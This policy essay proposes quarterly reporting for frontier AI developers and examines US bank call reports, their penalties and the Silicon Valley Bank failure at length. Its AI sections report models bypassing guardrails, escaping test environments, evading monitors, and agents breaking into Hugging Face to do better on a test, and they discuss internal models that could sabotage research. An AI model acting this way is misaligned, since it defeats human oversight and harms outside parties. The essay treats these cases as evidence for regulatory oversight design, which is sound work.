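# Mandatory periodic reporting for frontier AI developers, modeled on bank call reports

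## What a regulator of frontier AI would need to know, and how it could find out

Mandatory periodic reporting would require frontier AI developers to send a government a standardized report on fixed dates, much as every insured US bank files a report on its condition (a call report) each quarter. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program and do research across many fields. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the best known. Several laws set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 computing operations used in training.

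The case for such reports starts from the fact that AI companies know far more about their models than anyone else does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, compares their position to that of the tobacco companies, which publicly stressed doubt about the harm of smoking even as their own research confirmed it. The comparison fits AI companies' incentives better than their conduct. They publish a good deal that tobacco companies would have kept secret, including how often their models misbehave in tests, but they choose what to publish and when.

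### What outsiders cannot see

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of what governments would need to know: current and planned training runs, safety test results, the uses of each model, and accidents, including near misses. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds the developer's computing resources, including their suppliers and locations. By late 2026, such a list also has to cover models that companies never release. Most of this information is still not public.

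Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in operations (FLOP). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Part of the fall came from changes to the index, which revised its indicators and added new companies, some of them very secretive. Withdrawn disclosures are firmer evidence of declining transparency than the scores. AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 and withheld it in 2025.

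A training run is one continuous process of fitting a model to data or training it further. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reports that the largest runs usually last two to four months. It also estimates, from limited public information, that a developer knows one to three weeks before the main run begins that a model will pass a given size. A company can therefore know for months that a much larger model is coming while a government has no sign of it.

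A model can also stay hidden from outsiders after its training ends. Sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Outsiders sometimes learn about such a model from a result, as when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Such a result reveals one strength of the model but nothing about how the company controls it.

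Companies publish many evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, including tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking or help with weapons. But Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader cannot tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it had already seen the questions.

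Incidents are even harder to judge from outside. In September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken troubling steps, including bypassing guardrails, escaping test environments and looking for ways around monitors. Many of these episodes had not become public.

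The total is difficult to interpret because companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, some designed to provoke misbehavior, and most of the episodes caused no known harm. Anthropic published a rate for one model, Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in experiments where the task had no other solution. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts. A regulator cannot tell from the total or the worst case alone whether control is getting better or worse. It would need the same count, over a known number of runs, at regular intervals.

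### Why a company's own use of its models matters

Internal use is a developer's own use of a model, including models it never releases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) limits it to systems available only inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines it by task, counting any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or the production of training data, even if the public can also use it. The wider definition seems better for a regulator, because the same model poses a different risk when it can alter the company's own code than when it answers a customer's question.

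OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, as of mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. Running time is a poor measure of output, and OpenAI adds that people still set its research priorities. The company published these figures voluntarily and chose the measures itself. It also wrote that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself.

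One concern is safety, because models used inside a company often run with fewer safeguards and more permissions. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and systems that can read private code or launch training runs. Charnock and colleagues point out that such a model could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in software or corrupt the next model's training data if it had goals its makers did not intend or if an intruder had tampered with it. The fault would then carry over into new products.

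A model can also cause harm outside the company before it is released. During an OpenAI test that involved an unreleased model, hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to do better on a cybersecurity test. Mills reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the most severe incident the company had seen. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills in November that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

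The other reason is the risk of concentrated power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that build them, and by late 2026 people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. Doing so could keep dangerous tools away from criminals, but it would also give a few executives and employees sole control of a technology that may prove decisive in science, commerce or war, and leave them free to use it for their own ends.

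Releasing a model provides a rough check on developers, because customers, rivals, journalists and independent researchers start to probe it once they have access. They can't do this with a model that is only used internally. How much concern internal use warrants depends largely on the size of the gap between private and public models, which outsiders have not measured and know about only from insiders.

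### How to count compute

Of all the items on the list, compute is the one that regulators have found easiest to write into law. A developer can estimate it before training starts, it tracks cost, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on its own rules, gives the standard estimate for large language models:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

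Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

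A second method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips actually reach. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. If 40,000 of them ran at 40% of peak, the training run in the example would take 7.5 million seconds, or 87 days.

An official can check one method against the other. Erben and colleagues found that the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 estimates, and proposed that developers report both so that officials could ask about large differences. The European Commission accepts an error of 30% either way. With that margin, the true figure for the example could be anywhere from 0.84 × 10^26 to 1.56 × 10^26, which is a range that includes the 10^26 threshold.

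The formula describes pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of this stage's compute goes to the attempts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts reinforcement learning compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of pre-training compute, and developers have been expanding this stage since then. Inference, the running of a trained model, complicates the count further because extra computation at that point can substitute for training. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design and perhaps 10^24 in another that works longer on each answer.

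Counting only the compute used to train each finished model would also miss most of what a developer's chips do. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that most of this spending goes to experiments and other development work. To know how fast a company was progressing, a regulator would have to ask about its total compute and how the company divided it.

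### Four ways for a government to learn things

A government can get at all this in four ways, and each has a familiar counterpart outside AI.

An event report is due within a set time after something happens. Event reports are fast and focus attention on harm. But someone inside the company has to notice the event and decide that it meets the legal definition, so the absence of a report can mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody looked. Event reports also arrive one at a time, without the total number of runs a regulator would need to calculate how often such events occur.

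A release document accompanies a product, like the leaflet in a box of medicine. For AI models it is usually a model card or system card, which describes the model and its test results. It can be long and frank, but its timing depends on the company's launch plans, and a model used only inside the company may never get one. An internal model could do a great deal of work before any release obliged its developer to describe it.

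An examination is an inspection by officials who have access to a company's records, systems and staff. It can reveal the most, because the officials do not depend on what the company has chosen to write down. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. Bank supervisors also review internal documents and interview employees at every level. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would give officials similar powers over AI companies, including the power to observe internal meetings.

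Examination is also the most demanding of the four. It takes experts whom the companies can hire away at much higher salaries. Examiners' access to secrets makes them a target for hackers, and they may grow too deferential to the companies they watch. They also need some idea of where to look. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs information to oversee internal systems, but only oversight could force companies to disclose it.

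A periodic filing is due on fixed dates whether or not anything has happened. Even an entry of zero is informative, because it is a statement by the company that officials can later test. If the form stays the same, they can compare one quarter with the next and one company with another. The filing could cover an unreleased model as easily as a released one, and examiners could use a sudden change in a figure to decide where to investigate. Under Wills's proposal, companies file regular reports, and officials request more detail when something in them raises concern.

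Periodic filings also have weaknesses. The company fills in the form itself and can make mistakes, present itself too favorably or lie, which is why *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* holds that disclosure without independent verification is not enough. The figures also go out of date quickly, and a two-month training run can begin and end between two quarterly reporting dates. To keep test scores on internal models current, Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting them at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A government would also have to keep some of the most useful figures confidential, such as the split of compute between research and customers, because they would be valuable to competitors.

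A government can combine periodic filings, event reports, release documents and examinations, and existing laws already combine some of them. The open question is what periodic filings could add to the other three, and whether that would justify the burden on the companies that file them and the officials who read them.

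## The bank call report

Banking has the longest record of periodic filing. Every quarter, about 4,500 US banks file call reports (formally, Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income), which list what they own, what they owe, what they earned and which of their loans have gone bad. Banks and their supervisors have had to settle many of the practical questions that a filing for AI developers would raise, such as who signs it, what happens to a company that gets it wrong, and how an agency can change a definition without making the old figures useless. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 is the best recent test of whether the figures also give warning of a bank's failure.

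### From surprise dates to fixed ones

Call reports get their name because the Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises national (federally chartered) banks, used to call for them. Notes to section 161 of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* trace national banks' reporting duty to the National Bank Act of 1864 and an 1869 act. The Comptroller would request a report as of a past date, and the bank had to send it within five days of the request; after 1959, it had ten days. By 1960 the law required at least three reports a year.

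The statute gives no reason for choosing a past day. The usual explanation is that using a past day stopped banks from making their finances look better than they were. A bank that is short of cash can borrow some for a few days around a known reporting date, report a comfortable balance and then pay the money back, but it can't do that for a day that is already over.

Each national bank also had to publish its statement of resources and liabilities in a local newspaper, at its own expense. If its town had no newspaper, it had to use the nearest one in the county. Congress dropped the publication requirement only in 1994.

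The dates of call reports are no longer much of a surprise. Section 1817 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code now requires four reports a year from every insured bank. The Comptroller chooses the dates together with the heads of the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The dates are the same for all banks, normally the last day of each calendar quarter. Officials can therefore add up figures for the whole banking system as of one day, but each bank also knows in advance which day's books it will have to report.

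The form partly remedies this problem by requiring banks to report some balances as quarterly averages as well as quarter-end amounts. A bank that borrows cash for the last two days of June can greatly improve its June 30 balance but can barely improve its quarterly average. The Comptroller can also still require extra reports on other dates, or a special report from a single bank.

### Who files, and what the form asks

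According to the Federal Register's *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2025), 971 banks and savings associations file call reports with the Comptroller's office, 707 with the Federal Reserve and 2,798 with the FDIC. The three agencies set the forms through a joint body, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). The forms come in three versions, and the agencies estimate how long each takes to complete.

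| Form | Who files it | Estimated hours per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| FFIEC 031 | Banks with foreign offices, banks with assets of $100 billion or more, and some others under the capital rules for the largest banking groups | 86.25 |
| FFIEC 041 | Other banks with only domestic offices and assets under $100 billion | 55.56 |
| FFIEC 051 | Most banks with only domestic offices and assets under $5 billion | 34.99 |

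Under the FFIEC's general instructions (2023), a bank's total assets on June 30 determine which form it files from the following March, and it should then use that form all year. A small bank can choose the longer 041, and its supervisor can require the 041 if the bank does a lot of complex or risky business, such as trading in derivatives.

Even the shortest version of the call report, FFIEC's *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income for a Bank with Domestic Offices* (2026), runs to 66 pages. The form consists of schedules, each covering one subject. Schedule RC is the balance sheet and Schedule RI is the income statement, and most of the others give the detail behind these two. RC-C divides loans by type, RC-E divides deposits by type, and RC-L covers commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet. RC-R calculates the bank's capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or the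 deposit insurance fund do. RC-O supplies data for calculating what the bank pays for deposit insurance.

Many lines apply only to banks that cross a threshold. On the two longer forms, a bank whose construction and land loans exceed its total capital must give extra detail on those loans. One with $10 million or more in trading assets must complete a trading schedule. A bank therefore reports more as it takes on more of a particular risk, and no official has to decide this case by case. Banks answer some questions only once a year. Each December, for example, those filing the longer forms must report whether customers can carry out transactions on their websites.

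A bank has 30 days from the end of the quarter to file, or 35 if it has more than one foreign office. Citizens Bank's *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income for a Bank with Domestic Offices* (2026), a 63-page filing for the last quarter of 2025, reached the agencies on January 28, two days before the deadline.

Banks submit all the data electronically to a single system, the Central Data Repository, which runs automatic edit checks. Some checks are arithmetic, such as whether net interest income equals total interest income minus total interest expense. Others compare schedules. For example, a bank's income from managing trusts must match on the income statement and the trust schedule. A third kind flags unusual figures, such as a large change since the previous quarter, which the bank is then asked to explain. Edit checks are good at finding slips and contradictions, but a false figure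 entered consistently will pass.

When an error gets through, the bank can file an amended report, and its supervisor can order one if the error is significant. The agencies publish each bank's report, except for a few items such as the names and telephone numbers of the bank's contacts.

### One bad loan, from the ledger to the examiner

Past-due loans illustrate how a figure reaches the call report. Suppose a bank has lent $2 million to a machine shop, which misses a payment on May 10 and makes none after that. The bank closes its books for the quarter on June 30. It can choose any reasonable hour to do so but must apply that choice consistently. If staff make adjustments in July that belong to June, the bank must report them as though it had made them by June 30.

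The bank's staff then have to fit the loan into the form's categories. Their own system might list the shop under its branch or loan officer, but the form groups loans by type, and this one is commercial and industrial. Schedule RC-N, which covers past-due loans, has a row for each type and three columns. The first is for loans 30 to 89 days late, the second is for loans at least 90 days late on which the bank still counts interest as income, and the third is for nonaccrual loans, on which it has stopped doing so.

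On June 30 the shop is 51 days late, so the loan goes in the first column. The bank enters the full $2 million it is owed, because the whole loan is in doubt and not only the missed payments. By September 30 the shop is 143 days late, and the loan belongs in the third column. If the loan is well secured and the bank is in the process of collecting the money, it can go in the second column instead.

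A bad loan can also leave these columns without being repaid. If the bank gives up on collecting the money, the loss appears on Schedule RI-B as a charge-off. If it eases the terms to help the shop, RC-C has lines for loans modified for borrowers in financial difficulty. The bank could also sell the loan, and RC-N has a line for sales of nonaccrual loans over the past six months. These lines make it less likely that an official who sees the past-due total fall will wrongly conclude that the bank's borrowers have recovered.

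The agencies then turn the dollar figures into ratios and publish them in the Uniform Bank Performance Report, which compares each bank with a group of similar ones. If the bank in the example has $400 million in loans, and $6 million of them are nonaccrual or at least 90 days late, its ratio is 1.5%. That ratio is hard to judge by itself, but it looks like a problem if similar banks average 0.7% and this bank was at 0.6% a year earlier.

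Federal law requires an on-site examination of each bank every 12 months, or every 18 months for banks that meet certain criteria. Between examinations, according to the Federal Register's *Request for Information* (2025), the agencies review call report data each quarter, talk to the bank's managers, and may bring the next examination forward if the trend is bad. On site, examiners can open the machine shop's file and look for things that no edit check would find, such as a missed payment that the bank recorded late or extra money it lent the shop so that the shop could appear to keep up.

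### Signatures and penalties

The bank's chief financial officer must sign the report and attest that it follows the official instructions and is true and correct "to the best of my knowledge and belief." At least three directors, or two at state banks outside the Federal Reserve System, must also sign and declare that they have examined the report. The form also makes the board and senior management responsible for the internal controls behind the figures.

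The phrase about knowledge and belief could let a director sign without looking closely. But a finance chief who must sign every quarter has a strong reason to ask staff how they arrived at the numbers, and nobody at the top of the bank can later claim that the report was someone else's job. Separately, section 1005 of Title 18 makes it a crime to make false entries in a bank's reports to deceive its supervisors.

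Penalties for the bank itself come in three tiers. Section 1817 sets them for state banks outside the Federal Reserve System, and *Penalty for failure to make reports* (12 U.S.C. § 164) sets the same ones for national banks.

- **Up to $2,000 a day** for an honest mistake. The bank must have had reasonable procedures for avoiding errors and made one anyway, or have filed slightly late by accident.
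- **Up to $20,000 a day** for any other report that is late, missing, false or misleading.
- **Up to $1 million a day, or 1% of the bank's total assets if that is less,** for a false or misleading report that the bank filed knowingly or with reckless disregard for its accuracy.

These amounts are from the statute, and the current limits are higher because agencies adjust them for inflation. At the statutory amounts, an error left uncorrected for 30 days could cost a bank with $300 million in assets up to $60,000 in the lowest tier, $600,000 in the middle tier and $30 million, a tenth of its assets, in the highest.

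An official who finds a false figure can seek $20,000 a day without showing that anyone lied. To get the lower penalty, the bank must prove that the error was inadvertent, and it must have had reasonable procedures in place beforehand. Carelessness can therefore cost ten times as much as bad luck, which gives banks a reason to build sound reporting systems before anything goes wrong. Since the penalty runs until the bank corrects the report, the bank also has a reason to admit and correct errors quickly.

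The top tier covers false reports but not missing ones. Under these provisions, a bank that deliberately filed no report would face at most $20,000 a day, far less than if it had deliberately filed a false one. This hardly matters in banking, where supervisors have many other ways to put pressure on a bank. It could matter a good deal if a legislature copied the three tiers into a law for companies that have no such supervisor, because those companies would have less to lose by not filing than by lying.

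### What the report costs, and the attempt to shorten it

The agencies' estimates total about 726,000 hours a year for all banks. That is the work of roughly 360 full-time employees in an industry that employs more than 2 million people. It averages about one person's working week per bank each quarter. The estimates include time spent reading the instructions, gathering the data and filling in the form, but not time spent on records the bank would keep anyway.

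That exclusion makes the figure a poor guide to the burden of a new kind of filing. Banks already keep ledgers under common accounting rules, and much of the call report draws on them. AI developers have no equivalent for most of what a regulator would want to know. Two companies may count test runs or incidents differently, and they would have to agree on a method before they could file.

The law requires the agencies to review the call report every five years and remove whatever they no longer need. In December 2025, ahead of the next review, they published 21 questions, including which lines took the most time and whether banks well above $5 billion in assets should be able to use the shortest form.

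*Request for Information* (Stein, 2026) is a reply from the American Bankers Association, the industry's main trade group. The association accepts that the report is useful for supervision but argues that it has grown to serve secondary purposes, such as research on the industry. According to the association, most of the work comes from categories that do not match banks' own. Staff have to collect data from several systems, re-sort them by hand, and redo this work whenever the instructions change. A bank with a simple business also has to confirm every quarter that dozens of lines still do not apply to it.

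Some of the features the association cites are hard to defend. The form still has lines for a lending program from the Covid-19 pandemic, and some banks must itemize their postage costs. Outdated edit checks raise false alarms that staff have to investigate, and the error messages are often too vague to help. Deadlines can fall on weekends, as the one for the last quarter of 2026 will.

Other proposals would deprive supervisors of useful information. The association wants to remove the RC-N lines on additions to and sales of nonaccrual loans, saying that they add little. But if a bank starts the half-year with $5 million in nonaccrual loans, adds $4 million of new ones and sells $4 million of old ones, its total is still $5 million. Only the lines that the association would drop show that the bank's borrowers are still getting into trouble.

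Banks also disagree about what would help. The Independent Community Bankers of America, which represents smaller banks, has asked for the first- and third-quarter reports to be cut down to basic financial statements and key capital measures (Independent Banker, *ICBA urges agencies to streamline the call report*). Banks with under $5 billion in assets can already leave out some items in those quarters, but Stein argues that this saves them little because they have to change their process every other quarter. FinPro (2026), a consultancy, proposed rearranging the schedules so that each bank would complete only the sections relevant to it.

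In the document that asked what to cut, the agencies also argued for keeping the data. They wrote that detailed figures may show bad trends before a bank's main financial statements do, and that these trends are harder to spot when data arrive less often. If banks report less, examiners may have to visit more often or ask for more when they visit. The agencies also use call reports to set insurance premiums and judge mergers. For mergers, the law requires them to check whether the combined bank would hold more than 10% of all deposits at the country's insured banks.

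By the middle of 2026, the review had not shortened the form, and the longest version had gained two lines. FDIC's *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income (Call Report) for Second Quarter 2026* (2026), a letter to bank chief executives dated July 2, said that the agencies were still reading the comments. They planned to propose changes based on both the comments and the full review due in 2027.

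### Why it is more than a questionnaire

If the agencies sent out the same 66 pages as a voluntary survey, they would learn much less. Much of the call report's value comes from fixed definitions. Each line has a code and written instructions, and a bank cannot choose what counts as 90 days late. An official can therefore meaningfully compare one bank's 1.5% with another's 0.7%, or with the same bank's figure from five years ago.

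Keeping definitions stable also means changing them slowly and in public. The two new lines concern a capital requirement for subsidiaries of the largest banking groups, and the agencies expected them to add eight minutes to the time needed to complete the form. The agencies proposed the lines in July 2025, received no comments on them, published a second notice in December and first collected the data for June 30, 2026. New rules for reporting modified loans, like the one the machine shop might have received, took longer. According to the revision log on FFIEC's *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income for a Bank with Domestic Offices*, the rules first appeared as a proposal in September 2023, and the final version had a proposed start date of December 31, 2025.

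Banks can tolerate a 27-month wait because loans work much the same way from year to year. AI changes much faster, so a form for AI developers that took as long to revise would soon collect the wrong information. The FFIEC can act faster through the supplemental instructions it issues each quarter, which it used during the pandemic to explain how banks should report unusual items. These instructions can clarify an existing line while a proposed new one goes through the slower revision process.

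Even long-standing forms do not always fit new kinds of business. Banks now lend heavily to nonbank financial companies, such as private credit funds, and Stein complains that the call report and the separate report for banks' parent companies recently treated these loans differently. The common form made the figures look more comparable than they were, and according to the association, investors have drawn confused conclusions from them.

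The other support is the prospect of an examination. A finance chief who signs the report knows that an examiner with access to the loan files may check it within 12 or 18 months. The bank must keep the signature page with its copy of the data. Examiners in turn use the report to decide where to look, so reporting and examination each make the other more effective.

In 2026 the agencies began to scale back examinations. By August the OCC and FDIC had told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and had limited how far back they could look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). In September all three agencies made more small banks eligible for the 18-month examination cycle, and up to 188 might qualify (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*). A bank that moves from the 12-month cycle to the 18-month one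 will file six call reports between examinations instead of four, so its supervisors will depend more on those reports just as they are deciding how much to cut from them.

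## Silicon Valley Bank and the evidence on what call reports reveal

The more supervisors depend on call reports between examinations, the more it matters how much those reports reveal. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology startups and their investors and held about $209 billion in assets, is a hard test case. It failed on March 10, 2023, two days after its parent company announced a large loss on bonds, although the figures that explain its failure had been on file for months.

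### The figures on file

SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as investment in startups surged and the startups deposited the money at the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of its April 2023 review of its own supervision, describes how SVB put much of this money into long-dated mortgage bonds from the government and its agencies. The bonds had little default risk but a lot of interest rate risk, because existing bonds lose value when new ones pay more.

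Duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates. A bond with a duration of six years loses roughly 6% of its value for each percentage point that rates rise. The bonds SVB planned to hold to maturity had an average duration of 6.2 years and stood on its books at $91 billion, so each percentage-point rise cut their value by about $5.6 billion. Rates rose steeply in 2022. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), SVB also removed its hedges, which would have offset some of the losses.

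Most of the loss did not appear on the balance sheet. A bank can record a bond at roughly what it paid if it intends and is able to hold the bond to maturity, while bonds it might sell are recorded at market value. The bank must still disclose the market value of its held-to-maturity bonds. SVB Financial Group (2022), Silicon Valley Bank's parent, did so in its report to investors for the third quarter of 2022, which listed them at $93.3 billion on its books and $77.4 billion at market value. Fortune (2023) dates that report to November 7, four months before the failure.

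By the end of the year the gap was about $15 billion, against equity of $16 billion (University of Pennsylvania, 2024). Ignoring tax, SVB would have lost nearly all its equity if it had sold the bonds.

Whether SVB would have to sell them depended on its depositors. The FDIC insures deposits up to $250,000, so people with more than that in a troubled bank have good reason to withdraw their money before others do. About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, compared with an average of 41% at other large banks. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, puts SVB's total deposits at $173 billion, so about $163 billion was uninsured.

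Regulators had all of this information. The Federal Reserve took the insurance figures from SVB's call report and calculated the losses from the parent's equivalent filing, the FR Y-9C. The call report also has columns for the book value and market value of a bank's bonds.

But the group's main capital ratio made it look safe. The ratio was 12%, two percentage points above the average for large banks, because it left out the losses on the bonds. Under the rules in force before 2019, SVB would have had to deduct its losses on the bonds it might sell, which would have lowered its capital by $1.9 billion. That would have helped only a little. The Congressional Research Service (2023) cites Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman, who said 85% of the losses were in the held-to-maturity bonds and suggested that a stricter rule might have led SVB to classify even more of its bonds that way.

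SVB was also less unusual than it seems in hindsight. The same report cites research in which 10% of banks had larger unrealized losses than SVB, relative to their size, and 10% had less capital, which is several hundred banks on each measure. Only 1% had a higher share of uninsured deposits. SVB was in danger because it combined large losses with depositors who could withdraw their money overnight. The call report lists those figures on different schedules, so an official who ranked banks on one measure at a time could easily have missed the danger.

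Many investors missed it too, though they could read the same filings. On March 1, 2023, 12 of the 24 stock analysts who followed the company rated it a "buy" and only one a "sell". Moody's had not changed its credit rating since 2007. Some traders had noticed, and bets against the stock had been rising since April 2022.

### What supervisors did with them

Federal Reserve analysts used the filings well. *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the review, describes a June 2022 report that listed the banks with the highest unrealized losses relative to capital. SVB was on the list and was larger than any bank ranked above it. SVB also failed a quarterly screen for weak earnings starting in the first quarter of 2022, and a screen for liquidity, or ready access to cash, starting in the fourth.

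On February 14, 2023, staff cited SVB as an example in a briefing to the Board of Governors. They warned that banks with large unrealized losses "face significant safety and soundness risks." SVB failed 24 days later. The briefing was informational, and the Federal Reserve concluded that it was unclear how any of this analysis had affected the bank's supervision.

The bank also had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. Yet its liquidity rating was still satisfactory. Supervisors spent more than seven months on an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. They had discussed a 2022 examination of the bank's interest rate risk but postponed it until the third quarter of 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

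Supervisors were slow partly because they relied on a poor measure. While SVB had less than $100 billion in assets, they often judged the stability of a bank's funding by its ratio of core deposits to assets. Core deposits exclude large fixed-term deposits and deposits placed through brokers, which tend to leave first. SVB's customers kept their money in ordinary accounts, so a startup's $50 million balance counted as core. SVB's funding seemed fairly stable by this measure, but another line in its filings showed that nearly all its deposits were uninsured.

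SVB also improved its reported position by changing assumptions in its models, without reducing its risks. In April 2022 it changed an internal model to assume that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the model's estimate of its interest rate risk. At the end of August, its stress test showed that it would be about $18 billion short of cash after 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In October it changed two assumptions in the test, which cut the calculated need for cash by about $8 billion and $5 billion respectively. The Federal Reserve could not establish what the managers intended, but neither change brought in any cash. A bank has less room to do this on the call report because the agencies write the definitions.

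People who agree that the information was available disagree about why nobody acted on it. The Federal Reserve partly blamed a change in policy from 2018 onward, which weakened the rules for banks of SVB's size and left staff feeling they needed more evidence before acting. Scheduled supervision hours for SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had been "plenty assertive," but about compliance and governance instead of the risks that made the bank fail.

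Both explanations fit a bank with 31 open findings and no enforcement action, and one failure is too little evidence to determine how much weight each deserves. The first supports stronger rules and more forceful supervisors, while the second supports a narrower focus on financial risk, which US agencies adopted in 2026.

The run on SVB happened too quickly for a quarterly report to capture. On March 8, SVB's parent announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008. SVB's latest call report described its position 69 days before it failed, and the next was not due until the end of April. Readers of the filings could see months ahead that SVB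 was unlikely to survive a run, but not when one would start.

### How well filings predict failure

A single bank is weak evidence about call reports in general. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2024) uses balance sheets from 37,361 US banks, 5,120 of which failed. The data cover national banks from 1863 to 1941 and all commercial banks from 1959 to 2024, and the data for the later period come from call reports.

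They estimated each bank's risk of failure from a few ratios and the state of the economy. For the modern period, the ratios include net income divided by assets, which falls as loans go bad, and the share of assets funded by fixed-term deposits and borrowing from financial markets. Banks tend to use this more expensive funding when they are growing recklessly or running short of other funds.

The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, which is the probability that a model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen bank that failed within the next year than to a randomly chosen bank that did not. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored 86% for the period before federal deposit insurance began in the 1930s, and between 90% and 95% for the modern period. The models did nearly as well on data that the researchers had not used to build them.

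Banks in the worst 5% on both ratios had more than a one in four chance of failing within three years, which was 10 to 25 times the average risk, but most of them survived. That risk would justify sending examiners to every bank in the group, but not closing them all.

The models would probably not have placed SVB among the riskiest banks. It was still profitable, because the losses on its held-to-maturity bonds did not count against income, and only about 4% of its deposits were fixed-term. Its failure was also unusual because it lost nearly a quarter of its deposits in one day, while deposits at failing banks in the modern data fell by an average of only 2% between the last report and the failure. The ratios work well for banks that fail slowly through bad loans, as most failed banks have.

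Correia and colleagues also explain why prediction is possible. If depositors and supervisors reacted at once to bad figures, weak banks would close or recover quickly, and there would be little left to predict a year ahead. The models are therefore accurate partly because people are slow to act on what banks file, much as SVB's supervisors were.

### How quickly an examination goes stale

Examiners see far more than a call report contains. *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995) tested whether this makes their judgments better than a formula's. A CAMEL rating is the score from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically weak) that examiners gave each bank, based on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity.

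The researchers used call reports from the end of 1985 to work out how seven ratios, such as overdue loans as a share of assets, related to failures over the following two years. They then applied the resulting formula to reports from the end of 1987 and compared the results with the CAMEL ratings available on that date. Of the 9,880 banks in the sample, 244 failed between April 1988 and March 1990. For each method, the researchers counted how many of the failed banks were among the 10% it ranked as riskiest.

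| Banks included, by date of the data behind their latest rating | Number of banks | Failures in the worst 10% by rating | Failures in the worst 10% by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Last two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| All of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |

Fresh ratings did slightly better than the formula, but the advantage disappeared once the sample included ratings more than two quarters old. Among the 2,008 banks whose ratings rested on data from 1986 or earlier, the ratings identified 59% of the failures and the formula identified 95%. *Predicting Bank Failures* (Cole and Gunther, 1998), the later published version, dates the start of the decline in the ratings' accuracy to the second or third quarter after the rating.

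In the full sample, about 215 of the 244 banks that failed ranked in the worst tenth by the formula, and about 181 did by the ratings. But the formula's worst tenth contained 988 banks, and more than three-quarters of them survived the two years.

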